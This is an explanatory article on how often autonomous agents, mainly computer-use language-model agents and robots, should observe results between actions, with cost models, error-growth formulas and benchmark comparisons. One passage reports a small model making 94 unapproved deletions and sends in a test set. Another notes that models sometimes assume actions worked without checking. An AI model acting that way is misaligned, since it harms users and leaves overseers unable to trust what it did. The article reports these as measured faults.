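# When an autonomous agent should act without observing the result of each step

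## What it means to act without observing

An autonomous agent is a computer program or robot that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own actions. It can observe the result of each action before choosing the next, or carry out several actions and observe only afterwards. Control engineers have long studied this choice in machines such as thermostats and aircraft. Developers of learning robots and of agents built on language models now face it too, because every observation takes time and money, but an unobserved error persists.

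Suppose, for example, that an agent has to fill in a web form with 28 fields. The agent consists of a language model, which picks the actions, and ordinary software, which moves the mouse, presses the keys and takes screenshots. In one version, the model picks a single click or text entry, and the software performs it and returns a screenshot before the model picks the next. In the other version, the model writes out all 56 clicks and entries in a single response, the software performs them in order, and the model receives one screenshot at the end. Both versions can produce the same completed form. But if something goes wrong at the third field, the model in the first version can adjust before the fourth, whereas the model in the second has already fixed everything it will type in the remaining 25.

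Real systems tend to fall between the two. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) tested GPT-5.1 on a form of this size. The agent needed 38 tool calls when it handled the fields one by one, and it still needed 10 when it grouped them.

### The loop and its vocabulary

An agent works in a loop of observing, choosing and acting. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to a control engineering textbook, calls these stages sensing, computation and actuation. An observation here is information about the state of the world that reaches the agent's decision-maker before it chooses its next action. A screenshot that the software logs but never sends to the model does not count. The observation interval is the number of actions, or the time, between one observation and the next. It is one action in the step-by-step form and 56 in the other version.

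A system runs closed loop when it chooses each action using the latest observation, and open loop when it carries out actions already chosen without using what happens in the meantime. A boiler on a timer runs open loop, since it heats for the set hour whether the house is cold or not. When a software agent issues several actions in one model call and executes them before the model sees the results, those actions form a batch, and the agent runs open loop until the batch ends. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the difference. A model that acts one step at a time chooses the action at step *t* from the task, the history and the current observation *oₜ*. A model that batches chooses the actions for steps *t*, *t*+1, *t*+2 and so on from the same *oₜ*, adding only the actions it has just written to the history, because the observations *oₜ₊₁*, *oₜ₊₂* and so on do not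 exist yet.

Feedback corrects an action after an error is observed, while feedforward acts on a prediction of what will be needed before any error appears. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Buffering, feedback, feedforward* illustrates both with a heated room. A thermostat that switches the heating on when the room cools uses feedback. If it also has an outdoor sensor, it can use feedforward to start heating before the cold gets in, but it will overheat the room if somebody has meanwhile turned on the oven. Such feedforward errors accumulate unless something corrects them, whereas feedback can't respond until an error has appeared. A model that fills in a batch of form entries relies mostly on feedforward, predicting where each field will be and what it will accept.

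In robotics, the planned sequence is called an action chunk. It is the series of future actions that a robot's policy, the learned program that turns camera images and joint positions into movements, predicts from one observation. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions in the chunk, from the execution horizon, which is the number the robot carries out before the policy observes and predicts again. Only the execution horizon determines how long the robot acts without observing. With a prediction horizon of 15 and an execution horizon of 5, the policy plans fifteen movements and the robot makes five, then the policy discards the other ten and replans from a new observation.

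An agent can therefore plan many steps ahead and still observe at every step. In the simplest version of the method in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the robot observes every *k* steps and executes all *k* predicted actions, so its prediction and execution horizons are equal. If *k* is the length of the whole task, the robot observes only once, at the start. In the full method, the policy observes and makes a new prediction at every step, and the robot's next movement is a weighted average of all the predictions made for that moment.

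### Four checks that a batch affects differently

The same experiment has another detail that complicates the phrase "open loop". Inside the motors of Zhao and colleagues' robot, small controllers measure the joint angles at high frequency and correct them throughout. Between two looks by the policy, then, the loop is open for the policy and closed for the motors. Software agents have a similar layering, and much confusion about whether an agent "checks its work" comes from not saying which layer does the checking. Here is the 28-field form again, followed by a click on Submit:

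| Check | Screenshot after every action | One screenshot at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own observation | After each action | Once, after the last action |
| Automatic check by the surrounding software | At each action | At each action |
| A monitor's review | Every action, with an image of each result | Every action, if the software hands over the list before running it, but only one image |
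| A person's approval | Before Submit | Before Submit, if the software can pause inside the batch |

When actions are batched, the model itself does not observe the result of each one. According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for the interface through which the company's Claude models operate a desktop, Claude typically finishes a batch with a screenshot, and a developer can attach one if it does not. A screenshot does not guarantee that the model will check the result. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions worked without explicitly checking, and suggests an instruction that makes it evaluate the screen after each step.

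Automatic checks are code that runs at every action, whether or not it is part of a batch, and needs no model call. Anthropic tells developers to run a batch in order, stop at the first failure and return every later action to the model as not executed. The interface in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026) accepts up to 64 actions and waiting steps in one call, enough for the whole form, and halts if an action fails, a wait times out or a window changes. Vardanyan's software guards against a subtler fault, in which a page redraws itself and the number 10, which had referred to the "Cancel" button, now refers to "Delete". It attaches the page's version to each button's number, and a click fails if the version has changed. Such checks are quick and use little compute, but they catch only the errors a programmer foresaw and would miss, for example, a surname typed into the first-name box.

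A monitor is a person or program, separate from the agent, that reviews its actions and can stop them. A monitor that reads proposed actions loses little when the agent batches them, and may even see the agent's whole intention at once, but one that relies on images has far less to go on. Anthropic's interface has something close to a monitor. Its classifiers are programs that scan returned screenshots for prompt injections, which are instructions an outsider has planted on a page to hijack the agent. The classifiers steer Claude to check that an instruction really came from the user, but they do not stop the agent, and they work only when there is a screenshot to scan.

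When an agent runs actions in a batch, whether a person can approve a particular action beforehand depends on where the developer puts the approval request. If the software asks for approval between model calls, a batch that fills in a form and clicks Submit runs without a pause. Anthropic advises asking before each action runs, because one batch can complete a multistep operation. OpenAI's guide, *Computer use*, recommends letting the agent do all the safe work it can and asking immediately before the risky step. In a form, that step may come before Submit. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a field as transmitting it, so the agent needs approval before it types a passport number.

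### When a look would change nothing

Antsaklis (2011), in *Fundamental Characteristics of Feedback Mechanisms*, gives uncertainty as the reason engineers use closed-loop control. It follows that if the result of an action is certain, the agent already knows what it would observe and loses nothing by skipping the observation. An observation is also useless when the result is uncertain but the agent would do the same thing next whatever it saw.

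A standard formula from decision theory covers both. Let *U*(*a*, *o*) be the value of taking action *a* when the observation would have been *o*. An agent that looks can pick the best action for each *o*; an agent that does not must pick one action for all of them. The value of looking is the difference:

E[maxₐ *U*(*a*, *o*)] − maxₐ E[*U*(*a*, *o*)]

Here E is the average over the possible observations. If observing carries no penalty and the agent correctly uses what it observes, the difference is never negative. It is zero when only one *o* is possible or when the same action is best for every *o*.

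Suppose an agent types a postcode that lands in the wrong place 2 per cent of the time. If the agent sees the mistake at once, it loses 5 seconds retyping; if it continues without noticing, it loses 60 seconds later. Retyping every postcode as a precaution would take 5 seconds each time, so an agent that doesn't look does best to continue, and loses 1.2 seconds on average. An agent that looks loses only 0.1 seconds on average, plus the time it takes to look. Looking is therefore worthwhile only if the screenshot takes less than 1.1 seconds. If the later repair also took 5 seconds, because the final screenshot showed the empty field and the agent could just fill it in, looking early would save no time, even though the result would be as uncertain as before.

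Forms suit batching because they fit this second situation. Their fields are largely independent, so a mistake in one can be fixed at the end. Batching is less suitable once later actions depend on earlier ones. *OpenGCUA* (2026), an open project for computer-use agents, instructs its agent to put form filling that needs no visual confirmation into one script, but to look at the screen after about five to ten actions in the graphical interface, because a mis-click early in a script makes every later action wrong. In line with the formula, the same instructions call for a screenshot whenever the next decision depends on the visible result.

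Zhu and colleagues recorded what happens when an agent ignores that dependence. In a text simulation of science experiments, a model planned a batch of actions to put a glass cup into an oven, switch the oven on, wait and inspect the result. The cup stayed outside because the oven door was closed, but the rest of the batch ran anyway and the oven heated nothing. Across several models, agents that issued up to five actions per call scored 82.6 out of 100 in this simulation, while agents that issued one scored 89.4. The gap was wider in a simulated household where the agent worked from images, with scores of 56.6 for up to five actions per call and 66.9 for one.

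Those are substantial losses, but they may not carry over to forms. In the simulations, much of the world is hidden from the agent, so many of its actions are searches, such as examining an object or looking around a room to decide what to do. The result of a search is uncertain and directly affects the next choice, so searches fail both conditions for safely acting without observing. Zhu and colleagues' own system, which lets an agent batch more carefully, discards any ordinary action that the model had planned to take after a search.

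### From governors to action chunks

Engineers have used feedback since antiquity, when Ctesibius built self-regulating mechanisms. James Watt fitted a governor to his steam engine in 1788 to steady its speed, and Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier in 1927. Feedback let a machine work well even when its builder could not predict its load or surroundings. However, FBSwiki lists among the drawbacks that feedback can make a system unstable and can carry sensor noise into its behaviour. Control engineers therefore also developed a middle course, in which a controller calculates a sequence of future inputs, applies the first few, and only then measures again. The textbook chapter *Model Predictive Control* calls this "partial feedforward mode" and recommends it where the benefit of measuring at every step does not justify the extra sensing and calculation. An agent that runs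 a batch of actions and takes a screenshot at the end is using the same structure.

Early language-model agents observed the result of every action. In *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a model alternated between a written thought, an action such as a Wikipedia search, and an observation of the result. The researchers read 200 question-answering runs, half from ReAct and half from a model that reasoned without access to Wikipedia. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56 per cent of the failures without Wikipedia and none of ReAct's. However, ReAct made more reasoning errors and scored slightly lower overall on one of the two question sets. The study compared observing every result with never observing, so it doesn't show whether an agent has to observe every time.

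Many developers of computer-use agents have since decided that an agent does not need to observe the screen after every action. Google's *Computer Use* documents a loop with a screenshot after each action, and the preview version of OpenAI's tool accepted one action per call, but its successor accepts a list. *CUA-Gym* (2026) allowed several actions per turn without requiring them, and its model began batching actions without being told to during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The agent in the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) averages 3.1 actions per batch. One batch, for a form, contains 21 actions and ends where a dialog box appears whose content the model could not predict.

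Robotics researchers adopted the same practice for a different reason, compounding error. When a robot is trained to imitate human demonstrations, a small error leads to a position that no demonstration covered, where further or larger errors are likely. Zhao and colleagues borrowed the term "chunk" from psychology, where it means a sequence of movements that a person executes as one unit. Their method, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), and Diffusion Policy popularised the practice in the same year. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, report that leading systems now act for as long as half a second to a second between observations. Observing less often has frequently raised robots' success rates as well as saving computation, and researchers disagree about why.

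So a designer sets the number of actions between observations, or a model learns it, and neither one action nor the whole task is right by default. The model, the software around it, a monitor and a person may need to observe at different intervals, even within one task. For the 28-field form, the model can perhaps wait until the last field, the software should test every action, and the person may need to see nothing until the agent is about to press Submit.

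## Measure what each observation costs

In the postcode example, looking was worthwhile only if the screenshot took less than 1.1 seconds. An observation typically takes a language-model agent several seconds, most of it on the model's side. A developer who knows how long each part of an observation takes can work out how much time batching would save.

### Where the time goes

*cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) timed a mouse click in OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents do tasks in ordinary desktop applications such as spreadsheets and mail programs. The screenshot arrived 2.5 seconds after the software issued the click. Performing the click took 0.2 seconds, capturing and delivering the screenshot took 0.3 seconds, and the other 2 seconds were a fixed pause that gives the application time to respond.

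The model then has to read the screenshot and decide what to do, which takes much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took an average of 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task at low reasoning effort, its lowest setting. The desktop took 13.8 of those seconds, and the model and its software took 75.7. The agent worked in about six batches per task, so each batch took the model and its software roughly 13 seconds and the desktop a little over 2.

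Other agents divide their time in much the same way. In *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026), a web agent spent 78.6 per cent of its time on model calls to choose the next action and 13.8 per cent on the browser. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, profiled two older agents on 39 tasks. Screenshots took less than 2 per cent of the time, so speeding them up would have saved almost nothing. Planning took 53 per cent in one agent and 75 per cent in the other. Most of the remainder went on further model calls, in which one agent reflected on its last action and the other compared candidate plans.

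A language model retains nothing between calls, so the software resends the instructions and the earlier screenshots each time, and the model spends part of its time rereading them. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps in a long task could take three times as long as early ones. Rereading also raises the bill, because providers charge by the token, a fragment of text or image. If each call adds *s* tokens to the history, *m* calls read a total of *s* × *m*(*m* + 1)/2 tokens. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the size of one screenshot as roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. At 1,400 tokens each, filling in the 28-field form one action at a time would take 56 calls and 2.2 million tokens of screenshots, while batches of eight actions would take seven calls and 39,200 tokens.

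A provider can reduce this cost by storing the part of the prompt it has already processed. Anthropic charges 10 per cent of the normal price to reread that part, so the 56 calls would cost about as much as 294,000 tokens at full price, and the seven calls about as much as 12,700. The software can also drop old screenshots. Anthropic suggests keeping the latest three and removing older ones 25 at a time, because each removal changes the stored text and the provider has to process it again at full price.

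Network delay is small when the machines are close together. It was about 5 milliseconds between an agent and a desktop that Aggarwal and colleagues ran in New York. Delay on the way to the model provider is harder to see because it is included in the time of the model call. *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, gives two measures that help, the time from sending a request to receiving the first token and the average time for each later token. The network, any queue and rereading the input all add to the time to the first token, whereas long reasoning mostly adds more tokens after it.

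The kind of observation also matters. Some agents receive both a screenshot and an accessibility tree, which is a text description of every control in a window. In tests by Abhyankar and colleagues, generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds, and the tree could add thousands of tokens to every prompt. The tree was sometimes worth the extra time and tokens. On one task in the image editor GIMP, adding it to the screenshots cut the number of steps from 49 to 17. On a word-processing task, however, it raised the number from 21 to 50.

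### From one observation to a whole task

Some of these costs arise once per batch and others once per action. If an agent performs *n* actions in batches of *k*, the total cost is approximately:

*C* = *F* × *n*/*k* + *c* × *n*

*F* is the fixed time or money each call takes for the pause, the screenshot, the network, the rereading and the decision about what to do next. *c* is the time or money each action takes for the model to write out and the software to perform. *n*/*k* rounds up if the last batch is not full.

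A developer can estimate *F* and *c* by running the same tasks at two observation intervals. Aggarwal and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, on 50 OSWorld tasks. In one version, the model could batch as it liked. In the other, the software rejected any request containing more than one action and blocked further actions until the agent had fetched a new screenshot. The agent scored 91.62 per cent both ways, but the average task took 126.8 seconds with batches and 182.7 seconds with a screenshot after every action. With batches, the agent performed 19.9 actions in 7.14 batches. Without them, it performed only 16.5 actions but had to look 16.5 times. Those averages give two equations:

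7.14*F* + 19.9*c* = 126.8

16.5*F* + 16.5*c* = 182.7

The solution is about 7.3 seconds for *F* and 3.7 seconds for *c*. The value of *c* seems high for a click or a few keystrokes, but the token counts help to explain it. The agent generated 2,060 tokens per task with batches and 2,559 without, and solving for tokens in the same way gives about 80 per batch and 75 per action. The model probably spends much of the 3.7 seconds generating the tokens for each action, and batching does not save that time.

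At these rates, the 56 actions of the form would take:

| Actions per batch | Observations | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 620 |
| 4 | 14 | 312 |
| 8 | 7 | 261 |
| 56 | 1 | 217 |

Batches of four achieve three quarters of the possible saving. A single batch of 56 saves only another 95 seconds, and the agent fills in the whole form without looking.

This is a rough estimate. It uses two measurements to solve for two unknowns, which leaves no data to check the result, so a careful developer would add a third run with batches capped at, say, three actions. *F* also rises during a long task if the history keeps growing, and some actions take longer than others. In Zhang's browser, a scroll took 1.0 seconds, typing 2.6 and a click 3.7, so Zhang adds up the measured time of each action instead of using an average.

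The application limits how large *k* can be. In a study by Abhyankar and colleagues, two graduate students worked out a minimal sequence of actions for each of 369 OSWorld tasks, then grouped the actions that an agent could correctly perform from the same screenshot. Grouping cut the average spreadsheet task from 13.2 steps to 4.5, but the average Chrome task only from 5.8 to 4.3. It helps less in applications where actions often open new windows or pop-ups. If each avoided observation saves 7.3 seconds, grouping would save 64 seconds on the spreadsheet task and 11 on the Chrome task. Agents that decide for themselves which actions to group also leave many ungrouped. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report*, Qwen-UI-Agent issues about 40 per cent of its actions in batches.

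### Lists of actions and programs

Each ordinary tool call takes a round trip, in which the model requests an action and the surrounding software carries it out and reports back before the model continues. Computer-use interfaces that accept a list of actions, such as OpenAI's, need only one round trip for the whole list. Anthropic's example code includes two batch tools, one for the desktop and one for the browser. Anthropic advises developers to keep the single-action tools available so that the model can choose, and advises against batches when the agent is exploring or recovering from an error. In long sessions, a model can stop using its batch tool, so Anthropic suggests a short reminder if the model keeps issuing single actions.

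When the model writes a list of actions, it fixes every action in advance, whereas a program can decide what to do as it runs. *ProgAgent* (2026) uses the term "direct tool calling" for the ordinary method, which puts every result into the model's context (the text and images it reads at each call). In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that calls the tools. The program can contain loops, branches and error handling. It keeps the results in variables and prints only what the model needs to see.

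Anthropic's *程式化工具呼叫*, the Chinese edition of its guide to programmatic tool calling, gives the example of checking 20 employees' spending against their budgets. If the model calls the tools directly, it makes 20 round trips and reads thousands of expense items. It can instead make one call to run a program that looks up all 20 employees and returns only those who have overspent. Anthropic reports that programs improved performance on web research tests by 11 per cent on average and reduced input tokens by 24 per cent.

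Such a program is a batch whose length may be unknown when the model writes it. The program runs closed loop wherever the model has written a test, since it can read a result and choose a branch there, and open loop everywhere else. If an employee's records are missing and the model has written no code to handle that, the program may crash or report that the employee spent nothing, and the model's only evidence of the problem is whatever the program prints.

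Developers can give the program more or less freedom. In OpenAI's current example for GPT-6 Astra, the model runs Python code in a desktop session that stays open between calls, and the developer's software has to enforce execution limits and permissions. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a much more restricted system, in which a later call can use a field from an earlier result, such as the identifier of a meeting the agent has just looked up, but the program can compute nothing else. Because the programs are simple, software can work out which calls are redundant and which it can safely reorder.

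Programs save time only if the model writes them correctly. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared programs with direct calls for 14 models on 309 test items. Programs did at least as well for 11 models. The other three, all older, lost 20 to 27 percentage points because they wrote the code for a line break where the program needed an actual one, and the programs crashed. The experiment doesn't show what a model loses by not observing results, because its tools only recorded the calls and contacted no real service. When one call depended on another, a model writing a program worked out the intermediate value from its own knowledge.

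### A "single tool" that performs many actions

Code blocks also complicate a second comparison in *cua-speedrun*. Aggarwal and colleagues tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), on the same 50 tasks under two settings. The "batched tools" setting allowed several tool calls per response, and the "single tool" setting allowed one. However, that one call contained a block of code that could perform any number of clicks and keystrokes, so the setting limited the number of calls but not the number of actions.

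| Reasoning effort | Setting | Score (%) | Time per task (s) | Batches | Actions per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Single tool | 71.6 | 176.6 | 8.1 | 6.8 |
| Low | Batched tools | 73.6 | 149.5 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
| High | Single tool | 81.6 | 305.1 | 8.9 | 12.7 |
| High | Batched tools | 79.6 | 358.1 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| Maximum | Single tool | 85.6 | 606.3 | 12.2 | 5.0 |
| Maximum | Batched tools | 89.6 | 443.7 | 11.7 | 4.6 |

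With batched tools, Kimi K3 scored higher and took less time at low and maximum effort, but did worse at high effort. However, the last column, which divides the average number of actions by the average number of batches, shows that the agent performed more actions between observations in the "single tool" setting at every level of effort. The experiment compares two ways of packaging actions, and it can't show what happens when an agent observes the result of each action.

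The cost formula does not explain the result at high effort either. With batched tools, the agent used slightly fewer batches, about half as many actions and fewer tokens, yet took 53 seconds longer. One possible reason is that the model's servers were slower during that run. The researchers can't rule this out because they repeated only GPT-6 Astra's low-effort runs. The comparison with Astra at highest effort is the better guide to the cost of an observation, because there the software enforced the interval.

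### When a faster screenshot slows the agent down

Aggarwal and colleagues removed the fixed 2-second pause after each action and rebuilt the rest of the connection, so that a screenshot arrived between 2 and 28 milliseconds after the action. Desktop processing time for GPT-6 Astra's tasks, excluding waits that the agent requested, fell from 12.7 seconds to 0.3. But across five runs with each system, the average task took longer, 99.0 seconds instead of 89.5, and its cost rose from $0.53 to $0.91, while the score hardly changed.

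Screenshots now sometimes arrived before the application had updated the screen. In one case, the agent opened the Save As dialog and received an image without it. The agent took another screenshot 5.8 seconds later, without acting in between, and the dialog was there. The number of batches per task rose from 5.9 to 8.2, and the time the agent chose to wait rose from 1.1 to 4.7 seconds. About a tenth of a second would have been enough for the dialog to appear, but current models do not choose such short waits well. Some of the pause is therefore necessary, because an agent that looks too early uses a model call and learns nothing about what its action did.

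A screen can also change while the model is generating its response. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) had an agent click on a moving balloon. At the higher speeds, the agent always missed when it aimed at the balloon's position in the original screenshot. It always hit the balloon when the software updated the position just before the click, although the model took equally long to respond. Chen and Wang therefore recommend recording four timestamps for each step: when the screen changed, when the agent received the observation, when it committed to an action and when the application received it. A single figure for delay would not show which part of the loop to fix.

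### Comparing two intervals fairly

To measure how the interval between observations affects a particular system, a developer has to hold constant the model, its reasoning effort, the instructions, the tasks and their starting states, the step limit and the surrounding software. Reasoning effort is easy to overlook. When Aggarwal and colleagues raised it from low to medium for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a Google model, the score rose from 33.6 to 57.6 per cent and the average time fell from 492 seconds to 268, because the agent stopped repeating actions that didn't work. A developer who changed both the effort and the interval could easily attribute the results to the wrong one.

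The software should enforce the interval, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, and the developer should confirm from the logs how many actions the agent performed between observations. The developer should also check that the software carries out every action in a batch. Aggarwal and colleagues found that one widely used kind of agent software silently discarded every tool call after the first, so a model that tried to move the pointer and then scroll would only have moved the pointer. Such a fault would make batching look much worse than it is. Alternating between the two versions on the same days keeps changes in the provider's speed from favouring one of them.

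Four results are worth recording for every task:

- Success, with partial and full completion listed separately.
- Time from the moment the agent receives the instruction until it stops, divided into model time, desktop time and waits that the agent requested. The average should include failed tasks, because an agent that gives up quickly can otherwise look efficient.
- Cost, calculated from the provider's charges, along with the numbers of batches, actions and tokens.
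- Unwanted side effects, such as a duplicate booking or a message to the wrong person.

Success checks often miss side effects because they look only for the result the user requested. Kovalenko and Redchych count side effects automatically. Each tool in their test environment is labeled as read-only, as making changes the agent can later correct, or as taking actions it cannot undo. Software then replays the agent's calls and counts violations, such as deleting something without the user's approval, making the same booking twice or changing a record the agent had not read first. One small model made 94 unapproved deletions and sends in a single test set. The method needs no human reviewer, but it works only for labeled tools. Mouse clicks have no such labels, so for a graphical application the developer has to compare files, messages and settings before and after each task. OpenAI also advises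 developers to compare how well the agent recovers when the screen is not as it expected, which matters especially for batches.

### How many tasks are enough

With *N* tasks and a true success rate of *p*, the standard error of the measured rate, its typical distance from the true one, is:

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*)

If an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/50), or about 4 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so a measured 90 per cent is compatible with a true rate from the low 80s to the high 90s.

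Comparing both versions on the same tasks helps, because only the tasks that one completes and the other fails affect the comparison. If the interval made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The probability that five tosses all land the same way is 6 per cent, and for six tosses it is 3 per cent. By the usual 5 per cent standard, then, 50 tasks can establish a difference in success only if one version completes at least six more tasks than the other, a gap of 12 points. The gaps for Kimi K3 were 2, 2 and 4 points, or one or two tasks, so they don't show whether batched tools helped or harmed its success rate.

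GPT-6 Astra's equal scores also leave some doubt. Even if all 50 tasks had the same result in both versions, the versions could still differ on nearly 6 per cent of all tasks, since a difference that frequent has about a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in 50 tasks. The time saving is much more certain. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran Astra five times at low effort, the average time per task had a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds between runs, while batching at the highest effort saved 56 seconds.

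Adding new tasks is more informative than repeating the same ones. In those five runs, 48 of the 50 tasks received the same score every time, so 250 attempts supplied little more information about success than the first 50. For OSWorld, Aggarwal and colleagues chose 50 tasks to represent a pool of 295. Scores on subsets chosen this way differed from scores on the full pool by an average of 2.2 points for models that weren't used to choose them. This doesn't show that the 50 tasks represent work on an office's invoices or a hospital's forms.

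Suppose a developer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90 to 85 per cent. If each version runs different tasks, the standard calculation gives about 680 tasks per version. If both run the same tasks and their outcomes differ on 10 per cent of them, about 310 tasks are enough. Rare side effects need far larger samples. If none appears in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, and the developer would need about 3,000 tasks without one to be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in a thousand.

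## Estimate how an error grows before the next observation

A longer batch saves observations but gives an error more time to do harm before the agent looks again. Some errors fade on their own, while others persist or grow. Two formulas give a first estimate of the harm, one for a quantity that drifts, such as a robot's position, and the other for actions that either work or fail, such as clicks.

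### A state that drifts

Take a robot whose hand should follow a planned path, and let *x* be its distance from the path in millimetres. At each step,

*x*(*t*+1) = *a* *x*(*t*) + *u*(*t*) + *w*(*t*)

Here *u*(*t*) is the action, and *a* is the share of a deviation that carries over to the next step. The random disturbance *w*(*t*) has mean zero and variance *s*², and is independent from step to step.

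Suppose the robot observes *x* exactly at time 0 and then acts without looking. It can predict *x* with the same equation, leaving out the disturbances, which it can't foresee. The action appears in both the prediction and the reality, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The prediction error *e* therefore starts at zero and follows *e*(*t*+1) = *a* *e*(*t*) + *w*(*t*). After *k* steps the latest disturbance counts in full, the one before it has shrunk or grown by a factor of *a*, the one before that by *a*², and so on. Variances of independent disturbances add up, so the variance of the error is:

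*s*²(1 + *a*² + *a*⁴ + … + *a*²⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) = *s*²(1 − *a*²ᵏ)/(1 − *a*²)

If *a* = 1, every term in the sum is 1 and the variance is *k* *s*². In multiples of *s*², the formula gives:

| Steps without observing | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 11.8 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 10 | 84.9 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 20 | 3,338 |

A heated room behaves like the first column because it loses part of any excess warmth at each step. A boat that drifts sideways in gusts, with nothing to push it back, behaves like the second, and a broom balanced on a palm behaves like the third. With *a* = 0.8, the variance never exceeds 2.8 *s*², so a robot that has already gone five steps without observing loses almost no further accuracy over the next fifteen. With *a* = 1.2, the same fifteen steps multiply the variance by nearly 300.

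Because the actions cancel, a better open-loop plan can't reduce this uncertainty. An inexact observation increases it. If the robot's reading of *x* has variance *v*, the formula gains a term *a*²ᵏ*v*, which shrinks with *k* when *a* is below 1 and grows with *k* when *a* is above 1.

A developer can estimate *a* and *s*² by running the system without feedback while a separate sensor records what happens. The variance of the prediction error is *s*² after one step and *s*²(1 + *a*²) after two. If these are 4 and 6.56 square millimetres, their ratio is 1.64, so *a*² is 0.64 and *a* is 0.8 (or −0.8, if deviations change sign at each step). The developer can then check whether a single value of *a* fits by measuring the error after five or ten steps.

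### Actions that work or fail

A click either hits the right button or it doesn't. Suppose that each action in a batch of *k* fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, and that the agent discovers a failure only at the end of the batch. We can then estimate how many actions the agent will carry out after the first error.

Action number *i* comes after an error if at least one of the *i* − 1 actions before it failed, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁱ⁻¹. Adding this up over the whole batch gives the expected number:

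*k* − (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ)/*p*

For an agent that gets 2 per cent of its actions wrong:

| Actions in the batch | Chance of at least one error | Expected actions after the first error | Average when an error occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 0.85 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 33.2% | 3.38 | 10.2 |

Doubling the batch roughly quadruples the expected number, because a longer batch is more likely to contain an error and runs longer after one. When *p* is small, the formula is close to *p* *k*(*k* − 1)/2. On the 28-field form, one batch of 56 actions would run an average of 22 actions after an error, while seven batches of eight would run 3.8 in total.

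All of these actions are at risk, but some won't do harm because they don't depend on the one that failed. To estimate the harm using this count, a developer needs to know what share of the later actions an error typically spoils and how long each takes to undo.

The formula also assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every action, whatever has happened before, and that the agent notices and corrects an error at its next observation. For language models, there is evidence against both assumptions.

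### Do errors lead to more errors?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption with a very simple task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. If a model had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each turn right, its chance of a flawless run would fall below one half at turn 69 (ln 0.5/ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97). Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its error rate rose as the run continued, and its chance of a flawless run fell below one half within 15 turns.

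To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Very large models stayed accurate after a long history of correct answers, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This may be because a language model learns to continue text plausibly, and another wrong answer is a plausible way to continue a series of wrong answers.

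However, Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents also reason before answering, so this mechanism may affect them less than it affected the models that answered directly. The task is also much simpler than operating a computer.

Errors do cluster in newer agents on realistic work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a terminal or analysed biological data. In the software and terminal runs, where every step had a label, a step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. That ratio probably overstates how much one error causes the next. Hard tasks produce more errors than easy ones, so errors would appear to follow one another in the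 pooled data even if each were independent of the last. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves.

The same confusion affects claims about whether agents become less reliable as a task goes on. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than linearly with task length and concludes that errors at different steps are positively correlated. The researcher Toby Ord first explained agents' results with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time, but later concluded that the chance falls as the task continues. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that comparing different tasks can't settle the question. If some tasks are harder than others, the runs that have not yet failed will increasingly be those on easy tasks, so the failure rate will appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of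 the same task can separate differences in difficulty from changes in the failure rate during a task.

*Beyond pass@1* also argues that correlated errors make failure exponentially more likely than independent errors do, but this doesn't follow if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 2 per cent of actions are wrong and half of all errors are immediately followed by another. About 81 per cent of 20-action batches would then contain no error, compared with 67 per cent if errors were independent, because the same number of errors falls into fewer batches. Correlation is harmful when an early error raises the total number of errors, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

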